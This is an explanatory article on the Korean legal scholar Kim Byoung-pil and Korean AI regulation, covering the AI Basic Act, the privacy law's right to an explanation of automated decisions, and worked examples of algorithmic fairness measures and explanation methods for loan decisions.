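# Kim Byoung-pil on trustworthy AI, algorithmic fairness and explainability in law

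## Kim Byoung-pil's work and the Korean law it addresses

Kim Byoung-pil (김병필, also written Byoungpil Kim) is a South Korean lawyer and a professor at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). He writes about the law of artificial intelligence, mainly data protection and fairness. Policymakers often group these concerns under the term "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that meets requirements such as fairness, explainability, privacy, safety and accountability.

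Trustworthiness, fairness and explainability are not yet legal rules. A bank that refuses a loan because of a model's score cannot work out from the word "fairness" which groups of applicants it must compare, or from "explainability" how much it must explain to the person it turned down. Korean legislators and regulators have spent several years turning such terms into legal duties, and Kim has taken part as a scholar and as a drafter of official guidance.

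### Career

Kim studied engineering before law. According to his KAIST faculty page, *김병필 (Kim, ByoungPil)*, he took a degree in electrical engineering at Seoul National University in 2004 and finished at the Supreme Court's Judicial Research and Training Institute in 2009. He then spent nine years at Bae, Kim & Lee, a Seoul firm that now writes the South Korean chapter of Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026*. He also worked for the firm's Vietnam practice from June 2015 until he left in February 2018.

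Kim's work was corporate and included acquisitions in Vietnam, arbitration over a gas field in Iraq, and a royalty dispute between a Korean research institute and an English technology company. KAIST lists him as an invited professor in its school of business and technology management, teaching licence agreements and mergers, and does not list AI among his fields.

Kim belongs to the Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). His profile on the OECD website, *Byoungpil Kim*, credits him with several books and articles and with an "instrumental" part in drafting the Financial Services Commission's guideline on AI fairness for financial institutions and the Korean Copyright Commission's guidebook on generative AI. Such profiles tend to be flattering, and this one does not separate his contribution from anyone else's. Each document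 carries an agency's name, so its text is evidence of that agency's position but only weak evidence of Kim's.

### Publications

Little of Kim's scholarship is freely available in full. The free sources are mostly abstracts, English translations of his newspaper columns, and the official guidance, so an account of his views has to rely on the abstracts and columns.

Jeon and Kim (2019) wrote about Kim's own profession in *인공지능과 법률 서비스* ("Artificial Intelligence and Legal Service"). The paper described international law and accounting firms that had begun to automate work with AI, and small firms and start-ups trying to disrupt the established market.

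More important for fairness is a 45-page article of April 2022, *대규모 언어모형 인공지능의 법적 쟁점* (2022) ("Legal Challenges in Large-Scale Language Models"), which appeared seven months before ChatGPT. Kim sorts the legal problems of language models into three groups:

- **Collecting the training text.** Developers mostly scrape it from the web. That raises questions of copyright, the rights of database producers and fair use, and also whether scraping counts as intrusion into a network and whether a website's terms may forbid it without breaking competition law.
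- **Memorised personal data.** A model can reproduce personal information from its training text word for word. Kim's remedy is to de-identify or pseudonymise the text beforehand, that is, to remove whatever identifies a person or replace it with a code.
- **Bias.** A model can repeat the prejudice and hate speech in its training text. Kim thinks the law can do little here, because the harm is long-term, diffuse and cultural and it is hard to point to an individual victim. He expects society to rely heavily on self-regulation by developers, alongside technical attempts to remove the bias.

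The third argument applies only where there is no identifiable victim. That is plausibly true of a chatbot that keeps describing nurses as women, but a rejected loan applicant is an identifiable person who suffered a loss from a particular decision on a particular date. So Kim's doubt about regulating biased text does not carry over to biased decisions, and his work on the financial guideline is at least consistent with that distinction.

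*생성형 AI의 의료적 활용과 개인정보보호* (2023), an article on generative AI in medicine that cites Kim's paper, raises some doubt about his remedy for memorised data. It finds Korea's procedures for pseudonymising health data sound in themselves, but doubts that they still protect patients once a generative model runs inside a medical device.

According to the same article's reference list, Kim is the second of seven authors of *인공지능 시대의 개인정보 보호법* ("Personal Information Protection Law in the Age of AI", 2022). The first is Ko Hak-soo, who later chaired the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator. Kim's latest contribution to a book is a chapter on the uses of AI and the AI industry in a September 2026 textbook by 34 authors. Bang Eun-ju (2026) printed the opening part of the textbook's contents list in *인공지능의 법과 정책...각계 전문가 34명 저술*. The chapter on explainable AI is by another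 KAIST professor, Choi Jae-sik.

Kim writes short columns for a general reader, which the Korea JoongAng Daily translates. Their subjects vary widely (in March 2024 he asked whether people still need to learn foreign languages), but in some he argues about regulation. *How not to abuse AI*, from November 2021, is about the systems that choose what people watch and read. Kim wrote that YouTube's system has two aims: to get users to click and keep watching, and to get them to like and share. As a result, people see fewer views that differ from their own.

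Some experts want the operators to publish how their systems work so that society can monitor them. Kim recognized the good intention but raised a practical objection. Google at first ranked pages by the number of links from other sites, and a research paper made the method public. Website owners began to trade links, others made money by pushing pages up the ranking, and Google stopped disclosing how it ranks pages. Kim proposed no rule of his own and said the question had no easy answer.

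The objection is strong against publishing a ranking formula, because many people would gain by gaming it. It is weaker against telling one person why a bank refused them a loan, although a lender could raise a similar worry that applicants would learn the scoring rule and tailor their applications to it.

### Privacy as a condition: the 2023 column

The clearest example of Kim's approach is the September 2023 column *Artificial intelligence everywhere*, which starts from a technical fact. Powerful AI runs in the data centres of large companies because households and ordinary firms cannot afford the machines. To use it, people have to send their information over the internet to the operator, who may lose or leak it. Many institutions had banned ChatGPT for this reason.

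People would give up even more privacy at home, because a helpful household AI would have to know when they come back, what they do there and who visits them. Kim concludes that privacy protection "should not be selective but essential", because AI will not become an ordinary part of life unless people are confident that their privacy is protected.

Kim proposed keeping the information in the house or company by processing it on local machines that do not send it out. He conceded that capable hardware is expensive and uses a lot of power, so he looked to smaller models. Smartphone voice assistants, which once sent speech over the internet for processing, had already moved that work to a chip in the phone. Kim wrote that developers had so far competed to build bigger and more powerful AI, and he expected them to compete in future on reliable performance at lower cost and with less power.

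Local processing removes the risk of transferring data to an operator, but it does less to stop intruders. In the column's own example, hackers broke into an indoor camera in an apartment and leaked the footage, so a device that keeps its recordings at home still needs good security. Local processing also does not help when an organisation has to hold the data to do its job. A bank needs information about borrowers to assess them, so protection has to come from rules on what the bank may do with that information.

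### From principle to duty

In Korea, a principle such as privacy becomes legally binding only if the National Assembly puts it into an act. The act often leaves details to a presidential decree, which is also binding. Ministries and regulators then issue guidelines to explain to companies how they interpret the act, but these guidelines are usually not binding by themselves.

Korean AI ethics began with guidance that companies were free to use or ignore. Kim Hyo-eun, an ethicist at Hanbat National University (not to be confused with Kim Byoung-pil), recounts the steps in *인공지능 편향의 식별과 조정 기술*. Between 2018 and 2022 the science ministry drew up an ethics guideline and published a checklist. In June 2023 the national standards agency adopted a standard with ethical points for developers to consider and ways of checking them.

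Legislators meanwhile sought firmer rules in a bill of December 2022. According to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, the bill would have let companies launch AI services first and regulated them only if problems arose. The exception was high-risk fields, where it would have required advance notice to people and measures to make the system trustworthy.

The AI Basic Act, Korea's general AI statute, has been in force since January 2026 and turns the principle of explainability into a legal duty. Article 34 requires the businesses responsible for certain systems to have a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data, "to the extent technically possible". A lawyer can now ask whether a company has such a plan, but whether the plan is good enough depends on what the technology allows.

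Privacy regulation developed differently because a binding statute already existed and the difficulty was applying it to AI. In August 2023, some weeks before Kim's column, the privacy regulator announced that it would govern AI more through principles than through detailed rules. Shin & Kim's *AI 시대 안전한 개인정보 활용 정책방향 발표* (2023) reports that the regulator planned to create a team to advise developers on how the law applies, and to set standards for each stage from planning and data collection to training and service.

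One result was a model for managing privacy risk, which the regulator published in December 2024. According to Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, 「AI 프라이버시 리스크 관리모델」 제시* (2024), the regulator accepted that companies can hardly apply its existing requirements unchanged to AI services, and asked them to choose measures that serve each requirement's purpose and suit their service. This approach is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves companies less certain, before anyone complains, that they have done enough.

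### The statutes

An automated loan refusal in Korea can fall under three bodies of law, and legislators wrote them for different purposes.

The first is the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). It applies to controllers, the organisations responsible for processing personal information, and in principle forbids them from using that information for any purpose other than the one it was collected for. The National Assembly overhauled PIPA in March 2023 and added Article 37-2, which covers fully automated decisions.

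Companies may already put data to new uses if they anonymise or pseudonymise it, but developers complain that this often makes images, video and speech lose too much of their value for training. On 14 May 2026 a parliamentary committee approved a bill with a special provision for AI development, as Shin & Kim's *｢개인정보 보호법」 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026) describes. The bill still had to pass the judiciary committee and the full Assembly.

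Kim's column addresses the problem by keeping data where it is, while this bill would let more of it reach developers. The two approaches are not strictly in conflict, since even a small model that runs on a phone has usually been trained on data collected elsewhere.

The second body of law, on discrimination, is spread across separate statutes on equality of men and women at work, age in employment, and disability, each with its own scope. The National Human Rights Commission can consider a wider list of grounds, but it makes recommendations and cannot order a company to comply. In April 2022 it issued human rights guidelines meant to prevent violations and discrimination through AI. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), the guidelines have six chapters, beginning with respect for human dignity and with transparency.

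The third is the AI Basic Act. Its heaviest duties apply to high-impact AI, which covers systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Article 2 lists the fields, including hiring and loan screening. Besides the plan for explanations, the responsible business must manage risks, protect users, keep a human in charge of the system and document what it has done. The Act also requires labels on the output of generative AI.

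Within months of the law taking effect, members of the Assembly were trying to change it. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, all still pending on 7 August. Several concern security. One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. This designation would depend on what a model could do, whereas the existing category of high-impact AI depends on the field of use. Another bill would make companies set in advance what an AI agent has authority to do. Two would adjust the labelling rules, for instance by exempting simple edits such as colour correction.

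Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten colleagues proposed the bill closest to Kim's subject. It would extend the high-impact category to AI that significantly affects where employees work, which tasks they get and how the company manages them. Ahn links the bill to the spread of such systems beyond hiring and to fears of excessive control. Bias in allocating shifts or tasks can be harder to notice than bias in hiring, because no single decision looks like a rejection.

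The number of proposals has itself become a problem. On 6 November 2026 the national AI strategy committee adopted a framework that centres on the AI Basic Act and guides ministries in writing and amending their own laws. Jo Byeo-ri (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*, quotes the committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, who said the current Assembly had 477 AI bills and that they were arriving at more than four times the previous Assembly's monthly rate. The framework does not change PIPA or the discrimination statutes, which each have their own test for the same refused loan.

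## Algorithmic fairness and the law of discrimination

Kim's longest work on discrimination is *인공지능 공정성 심사 기준에 관한 연구* ("Assessing Fairness in Artificial Intelligence"), the thesis for which Seoul National University awarded him a law doctorate in August 2023. Lawmakers in several countries want to use audits to keep AI fair, and an auditor needs a definition of fairness that is precise enough to calculate. Researchers have proposed many definitions, but they have also proved that a model usually cannot meet several of them at once, so someone has to choose. Kim set out to find which choice the law could justify for each kind of AI.

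Kim did not think existing law settled the question of algorithmic fairness. He thought legal tests for discrimination were hard to apply to a model and that statistical measures of fairness seemed to conflict with existing discrimination law.

### How a model comes to discriminate

A loan model applies patterns from past cases to new applicants, and it can put one group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. The political scientist John Patty connects algorithmic fairness with statistical discrimination, an older idea in which a decision-maker who reasons correctly from limited information still produces unfair outcomes.

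Models often inherit bias from the records used to train them. If a bank trains a model on its loan officers' past approvals, and the officers were harder on women, the model will reproduce that bias. Training on repayments avoids this, but the bank has repayment records only for the people it lent to. The statistician Kim Yong-dai of Seoul National University, who has no connection to the thesis, gave other examples of inherited bias in an October 2025 seminar, including a search service that showed more crime-related advertisements to people who searched for names associated with Black people.

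Records can also describe one group less well than another. Someone who has never borrowed may be able to repay a loan but has few records to show it. Jang Hyo-sun discusses such people in Korean credit scoring in *인공지능(AI) 기반 신용평가 시스템(CSS) 규제 방향 연구*. Lenders increasingly use non-financial data to assess them, and Jang warns that this risks unfair discrimination and intrusion into their private lives.

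Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem, because other inputs, such as postcode or level of education, can act as proxies. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) examined 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A simple model that did not use sensitive attributes still gave the marginalised group favourable results at only 0.67 times the rate of the comparison group. A neural network predicted defaults better but had a worse ratio, 0.58. These ratios are rough because the researchers had no ethnicity records and inferred the group from surnames and postcode clusters.

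Finally, a model can be about equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of mistakes for each. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. COMPAS did not use race as an input, and its defenders could answer that Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend equally often. Both claims were correct, and the dispute was about which mattered for fairness.

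### Three measures and a loan example

To state the measures exactly, let D = 1 if the bank approves an applicant and 0 otherwise, and let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The groups are A and B, and P(D = 1 | A) is the share of group A that the bank approves.

- Demographic parity holds when both groups receive approvals at the same rate: P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B).
- Equalised odds holds when the groups have the same true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B), and also the same false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B). Good borrowers then have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do bad ones.
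- Predictive parity holds when an approval is correct equally often in each group: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B).

Suppose 100 people apply from each group. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. In both groups, the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
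| Approved, would repay | 48 | 32 |
| Approved, would default | 8 | 12 |
| All approvals | 56 | 44 |
| Share of approved who repay | 85.7% | 72.7% |

Equalised odds holds by construction. Demographic parity fails, since group B's approval rate is 0.786 times group A's (44 divided by 56). Predictive parity fails too, by 13 percentage points.

Both groups now have a reasonable complaint. Members of B receive fewer loans. Members of A can object that the bank accepts riskier borrowers in B, since it approves 44 people there although only 40 would repay, while in A it approves 56 although 60 would repay.

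### Why the measures conflict

The conflict does not depend on the numbers in the example. Write p for the share of a group that would repay, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. The approval rate is then

tp + f(1 − p) = f + p(t − f).

If a lending model approves good borrowers at the same rate in both groups, and bad borrowers at the same rate in both groups, but the share of good borrowers differs between the groups, their overall approval rates must also differ. The only exception is a model that approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, which is useless because it doesn't distinguish between them.

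For predictive parity it is easier to use odds, meaning the number of approved people who repay for each one who defaults:

odds among the approved = (t/f) × p/(1 − p).

The model multiplies each group's odds by t/f, which is 4 in the example. Group A's odds rise from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 6, and Group B's rise from about 0.67 (40 to 60) to about 2.7. Because the factor is the same for both groups, their odds remain different if they were different at the start.

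If f is zero, the bank never lends to anyone who would default, so every approval is correct in both groups. But if the model still turns away some good borrowers, its refusals are wrong more often in the group with more good borrowers. Only a perfect model removes the mismatch from both approvals and refusals. Miconi (2017) proved a general version of this result in *The impossibility of "fairness"*. When groups differ in how common the predicted event is, a model can satisfy at most one of three conditions: equal error rates, equal predictive values, and an equal ratio of predictions to actual events. The only exceptions are a perfect model and one that gives everybody the same answer.

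Reducing one disparity between the groups would increase another. To make approvals in B as reliable as in A while still approving 32 good borrowers, the bank would have to cut the number of defaulters it approves in B from 12 to about 5. Approvals in B would fall to 37, and the approval ratio between the groups to 0.67. In practice, a stricter rule would probably also turn away some good borrowers. Group B contains no more than 40 people who would repay, so if the bank instead raised approvals there to 56, at most 71% of those approved would repay, against 86% in A.

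### Kim's choice

According to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, some researchers relax conflicting fairness measures until a model can approximately satisfy them, while others rank some measures above the rest. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that policy documents on AI demand fairness without saying how to choose between competing versions of it.

Kim's answer depends on the kind of model. Recognition models, which his English abstract calls "cognitive", identify things such as images or voices. "Discriminative" models, a technical term that implies no prejudice, sort cases and are widely used to support or automate decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Generative models produce text and images.

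He simulated the first two kinds by creating training data with built-in discrimination, training models on it and checking which fairness criteria they violated. In one scenario the groups differed in underlying ability, and in another they had the same ability but the recorded characteristics were biased. He concluded that auditors of recognition models should first check whether the groups have equal false positive and false negative rates (equalised odds). He favoured equal positive and negative predictive values for discriminative models. This second conclusion is more cautious in the Korean abstract, where such equality "may" be a suitable measure at first sight, than in the English one.

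The two kinds are worth separating because a forecast depends on events that have not happened yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a phone's face recognition, by contrast, is right or wrong at the moment it runs, because the person holding the phone either is the owner or is not. If 70% of the people whom a forecasting tool marks as likely to reoffend do so, the tool may be accurate even though a particular person never reoffends. Developers of face recognition can try to bring every group's errors close to zero, and Kim's thesis treats better performance as the long-term remedy there. A lender cannot reduce errors that far, because repayment depends partly on future illnesses and job losses.

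The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended a related standard, calibration within groups. Under this standard, among people in each group with a given risk score, the share for whom the event happens should match the score. Otherwise the same score would mean different things for different people. Lily Hu objects that the people in any two groups also belong to countless other groups, and an imperfect model cannot be calibrated for all of them.

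Calibration also permits some crude lending. Suppose a bank scores everyone only by district, and both groups repay equally often within each district. The score means the same for both groups, but good borrowers in poor districts lose out because the bank ignores their incomes. Kim does not treat the existing measures as sufficient either, and proposes alternative ways of auditing in the thesis.

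Kim knew the true ability of every person he invented for his simulations, but a bank never knows this about real people. A bank can calculate predictive values from its own records, but if those records are biased, the values will be too, and the calculation won't reveal the bias. The simulations are therefore useful for showing what a measure does under known conditions, but much less useful for showing which conditions apply to a particular bank.

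In *Heterogeneity of AI-Induced Societal Harms and the Failure of Omnibus AI Laws* (2023), Park, who supervised Kim's thesis, argues that the harms of AI mirror problems that already exist in each field, and objects to laws that put every high-risk system under the same package of rules. Kim's claim that the right measure depends on the use is narrower, and someone could accept it and still support a general AI law.

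The thesis's discussion of generative models builds on Kim's 2022 argument that biased text seldom has an identifiable victim. He thinks providers will inevitably have to audit their own generative models in advance, and he calls for test data and measures suited to the models people use in Korea.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Korea

Korean discrimination statutes do not mention any of the three measures, so how they correspond to the law is open to debate. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, says the standards for biased AI are unclear because Korea has no comprehensive anti-discrimination act.

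Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The three measures are poor tests for it because they compare groups' results and do not show why any one decision was made. A better test is to change only the attribute in a single application and see whether the decision changes. Even this test fails if the model relies on a proxy, because changing "female" to "male" does not affect a model that uses postcode as a proxy for sex.

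Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The clearest Korean definition is in the statute on equal employment for men and women. Under that statute, an employer discriminates by applying the same condition to everyone if considerably fewer members of one sex can meet it, that sex suffers as a result, and the employer cannot prove that the condition is justified. Comparing how many men and women can meet the condition is close to demographic parity.

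Equalised odds and predictive parity are more relevant to the justification. An employer or lender will usually defend its score by saying that it identifies good workers or borrowers. That defence is weaker if the score misses good female candidates much more often than good male ones. A failure of predictive parity can also raise a suspicion of direct discrimination. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may have demanded more of women. This isn't proof, because average repayment rates can differ between two groups that faced the same pass mark.

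In December 1999, the Constitutional Court struck down a rule that gave former soldiers extra marks in civil service examinations. The rule did not mention sex, but almost no women could benefit from it. Algorithms rarely produce such a large gap, and a ratio like 0.786 is much harder to judge.

### Whether a gap proves discrimination

A statistical gap alone does not prove unlawful discrimination in Korea. The first difficulty is whether any statute applies. The definition above covers employment, so a woman has a clearer claim if a neutral model rejects her for a job than if a similar model refuses her a loan. The ban on age discrimination also covers employment. The disability discrimination act does cover lending, and it includes indirect discrimination. The Financial Consumer Protection Act forbids financial firms to discriminate unfairly in contract terms on grounds such as sex, education,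 disability or social status without a justifiable reason. Its wording fits direct discrimination better than the effects of a neutral score, and it is debatable whether "contract terms" covers a refusal to lend.

The gap may also be due to chance. If a bank really approved both groups at the same rate, a difference of 12 approvals or more would still appear in about 10% of samples the size of the one in the example. With thousands of applicants in each group, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

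People often judge whether a disparity is too large by the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. US federal agencies adopted this rule of thumb for hiring in 1978, and even in that setting it does not define unlawful discrimination. The Korean equal employment statute uses the phrase "considerably fewer" and gives no number. In small samples, a single decision can also change the result. The bank in the example fails the rule with 44 approvals in group B and passes with 45.

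The bank would then have to justify the gap in approvals. A lender has a legitimate interest in being repaid, and in the example the different repayment rates account for the whole gap. That is a strong defence if the rates are real, but the bank would need to show that its records measure both groups properly. A court could still consider whether another model would have served the bank nearly as well with a smaller gap. The Southern European researchers reweighted their training data to balance the groups, which raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85. This lowered AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks risky applicants above safe ones, by 1.1 points. A lender with an alternative that reduced performance so little would struggle to show that its original gap was necessary.

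The burden of proof can decide such a case, because the bank holds the model and the data. In disputes under the equal employment statute, the employer bears the burden. Under the disability act, the complainant must prove the discriminatory conduct, and the other side must then prove that disability was not the reason for it or that the conduct had a justifiable ground.

### A study of Korean credit data

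Choi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Fairness in Financial AI Models through Constraint-Based Bias Mitigation*, tested corrections for bias on loan histories and delinquency records from Korea Credit Information Services. They also created synthetic data in which two groups had different risks. Their basic model was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, and applicants on one side of a boundary get the loan.

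The researchers corrected this model in two ways. In the first, they looked for the most accurate model whose scores had almost no statistical association with the protected attribute. Formally, they required

|(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)| ≤ c,

where N is the number of applicants, zᵢ is applicant i's protected attribute coded as 0 or 1, z̄ is its average, and d(xᵢ) is the applicant's distance from the approval boundary. The left side is a covariance, and a smaller c permits less association. In the second, they reversed the task and made the covariance as small as possible while limiting how much the model's prediction loss could grow.

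| Model | Accuracy | Approval ratio | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.81 | 170% | 0.239 |
| Limit on covariance | 0.75 | 98% | 0.012 |
| Limit on prediction loss | 0.72 | 99% | 0.016 |

The uncorrected model approved one group 1.7 times as often as the other. The ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher was therefore 0.59, well below the four-fifths threshold that Choi and colleagues adopted from American practice. Both corrections nearly closed the gap, but one lowered accuracy by six points and the other, oddly the one meant to protect accuracy, lowered it by nine. When the researchers treated birth year, sex and nationality in turn as the protected attribute, the ratio was between 98% and 102%.

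These figures are weaker evidence about Korean lending than they look. An "approval" in the study was a risk score between 0 and 0.15, which the researchers calculated from each person's delinquencies relative to their loans. It was not a bank's decision or a record of who repaid, so accuracy here means agreement with the researchers' own formula. The researchers do not report separate results for the real data and the synthetic data, which was designed to contain inequality. They also split people into two age groups at the median birth year, which could hide a disadvantage that affects only the very old.

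The study also reports no error rates or predictive values for each group, so although it shows that a lender can bring approval rates together, it doesn't show whether the corrected model meets equalised odds or the standard Kim prefers for this kind of model.

### Correction as unequal treatment

All these corrections require the protected attribute, and a section of Kim's thesis discusses the resulting conflict between the standards for direct and indirect discrimination. A lender that ignores sex may leave an unlawful gap in place, but if it uses sex to close the gap, it may be treating people differently because of their sex.

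The severity of the clash depends on where the lender uses the attribute. Using it only to measure the gap changes nobody's result, although collecting the data raises privacy questions. Using it in training, as in the Korean study, can change how much weight the model gives to income or past loans. If the finished model does not take sex as an input, a man and a woman with identical applications get the same answer. An applicant who loses out could still object because the designers considered sex when choosing the weights, but would find it hard to point to a decision in which the bank treated that applicant differently because of sex.

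Separate pass marks are much harder to defend. If the bank in the example lowers the mark for group B, it will refuse some members of group A whose scores would have earned a member of group B a loan. That is direct discrimination on its face, so the bank needs an exception.

Korean law has some exceptions for affirmative action. The equal employment and disability statutes exempt measures that those acts or other laws provide for, but this does not clearly cover a private company's own adjustment to its model. The National Human Rights Commission Act has a broader exception, under which temporarily preferring a group is not discrimination if the aim is to remove existing discrimination. However, that definition governs the Commission's own work, which results in recommendations. The Financial Consumer Protection Act has no such exception, so a bank that set different pass marks for two groups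 would have to argue that correcting the gap between them is itself a justifiable reason. It would be legally safer for the bank to change the model for everyone, for instance by dropping a postcode variable that widens the gap and adds little to the prediction.

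## The right to an explanation of an automated decision

A rejected applicant can rarely tell whether a lender discriminated or had a wrong record without knowing how the model processed the application. Since 15 March 2024, Article 37-2 of PIPA has given people a right to ask for an explanation or review of an automated decision. It also gives them a right to refuse such a decision, but that right is much narrower, and many borrowers will not have it.

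Kim does not analyse Article 37-2 in his freely available columns and abstracts. The data protection book he co-wrote appeared in 2022, the year before the National Assembly added the article.

### Which decisions count

Article 37-2 covers decisions "made by processing personal information with a completely automated system", in the translation in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*. It expressly includes AI systems. Shin & Kim reported in March 2024 that the privacy regulator considers a decision completely automated if nobody with proper authority took a real part in it. The regulator also requires the controller to make the final decision, so the article doesn't cover a website that recommends news, because the reader chooses what to open. The decision must also directly affect the person's rights or duties, which a simple identity check does not.

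Many government decisions are outside the article. A separate statute, the General Act on Public Administration, lets authorities fully automate a "disposition" (a formal decision such as a permit or a penalty) unless the law leaves them discretion, as APC notes. According to Kim Yeon-jin (2023), in *개정 개인정보 보호법에 관한 시론적 고찰*, Park Joo-min, a member of the Assembly's judiciary committee, objected on 16 January 2023 that the new article would conflict with that statute, and the committee excluded automated dispositions a month later.

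Because the exclusion is part of the definition of an automated decision, it removes both the right to an explanation and the right to refuse. Yet in March 2023 the regulator cited the selection of welfare recipients as an example of what the article was for. If an authority makes that selection through an automated disposition, applicants have to rely on administrative law, which generally requires the authority to give reasons.

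### When a person can refuse

A person can refuse an automated decision only if it significantly affects their rights or duties. According to Kim Dong Hyeon and Park Do Hyun (2024), in *Automated decision-making in South Korea*, the regulator's guidance looks at whether the decision concerns life, safety or basic rights, whether it takes a right away or imposes a duty that is hard to accept, how long the restriction lasts, and whether the person can avoid or undo the effect. (Neither author is Kim Byoung-pil or the Park who supervised his thesis.)

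When someone refuses an automated decision, the controller must stop applying it or have a person make it again. The second decision can be the same as the first. The controller can decline to do either if it has what the English translation calls a "compelling reason". The Korean phrase, 정당한 사유, is closer to "justifiable ground", which is a lower bar. The law firm Hwawoo (2024) explains that under a standard the regulator drafted in May 2024, the controller would weigh the interests on each side.

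The right to refuse also has exceptions. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, a person cannot refuse a decision that they consented to, that a law provides for, or that is needed for a contract. A loan applicant normally signs a consent form and is asking for a contract, so the exceptions will often apply. However, on the reading that Shin & Kim report, a consent form or contract removes the right to refuse only if it clearly stated in advance that the decision would be automated. A general consent to data processing would not be enough. Even when an exception applies, the person can still ask for an explanation or a review.

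### What the controller must explain

The presidential decree under PIPA sets out the content. According to the official English version in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act*, the controller must give a "concise and meaningful explanation" that includes:

1. the result of the decision;
2. the types of major personal information used;
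3. the major criteria, such as the effect of those types of information on the decision;
4. the procedure, such as how the controller processed the major information.

If the decision has no significant effect on the person, the controller can give the general information that it must already publish. In a review, the person submits an opinion or further information. The controller must consider whether it can take this into account, and must report the outcome.

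The controller has 30 days to answer and can extend the period twice, by up to 30 days each time, if it has justifiable grounds. Someone refused a loan for a deposit due next month could therefore wait three months for the reasons. Hwawoo warns companies that breaching these rights can lead to a fine of up to 30 million won.

This version of the decree dates from 12 March 2024, and the main amendments since then have been about other matters. In February 2026 the government widened the right to transfer one's data between companies, as BKL's *Expansion of the Right to Request Data Portability Across All Industries* (2026) describes. Amendments to PIPA itself on data leaks, fines and privacy officers took effect in September. The bill on personal data for AI development was still in the Assembly in May and passed on 20 August, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development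 Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). It will take effect six months after promulgation.

### Two ways to explain one refusal

Suppose a bank's model starts every applicant at 600 points, and the bank lends to anyone who ends with at least 560. One applicant loses 70 points for late payments and 30 for a short credit history, and gains 20 for income. The score is 600 − 70 − 30 + 20 = 520, so the bank refuses the loan.

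Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output. Here the shares are −70, −30 and +20, which add up to the 80-point drop from 600 to 520.

A counterfactual explanation states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Without the late-payment penalty, the applicant would have scored 590 and got the loan. Removing the short-history penalty instead would have given a score of 550, still too low for the loan.

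A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. This applicant is 40 points short, so a late-payment penalty of 30 instead of 70 would also have been enough, as would removing the short-history penalty and earning 10 more points for income. The bank has to choose which to report, and the most useful ones involve changes the applicant can make or records the applicant can dispute.

Anyone can read the attribution off this model because its penalties add up. In most modern models the inputs interact, so the attribution can't be read off directly, and a common solution is the Shapley value from game theory. It is calculated by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one makes to the output.

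Suppose a second model deducts 50 points for late payments alone, 10 for a short history alone, and 100 for both together. Late payments account for 50 points if counted first and 90 if counted after the short history, an average of 70. The short history accounts for 10 points if counted first and 50 if counted second, an average of 30. The applicant gets the same score and the same attribution as before. But removing the short history would leave a 50-point penalty, so the score would rise to 570 and the bank would lend. Two applicants with identical attributions may therefore need different advice.

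The next table compares both methods with the decree, using the first model.

| Required item | Feature attribution | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The bank must add it | The bank must add it |
| Major types of information | Late payments, credit history, income | Only those in the reported change |
| Major criteria and effects | −70, −30, +20 | Removing the late-payment penalty reverses the refusal |
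| Procedure | Not supplied | Not supplied |

Attribution comes closer to the decree's list, although it leaves out the 560-point threshold, which is surely a major criterion. Neither method describes the procedure, so the bank also needs ordinary records of where it got the payment history and who, if anyone, looked at the file.

The counterfactual is more useful to someone deciding whether to ask for a review. Correcting the record will reverse the refusal if the late payments belong to another person with the same name, but not if the only mistake is in the length of the credit history.

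The decree requires the explanation to give the effect of each type of information but does not clearly require numbers. A bank worried that applicants will game its model, the concern in Kim's 2021 column, might say only that late payments counted most and the short history came second. The applicant could not tell from this ranking that fixing the short history would not help. One counterfactual sentence would supply that information without revealing the formula.

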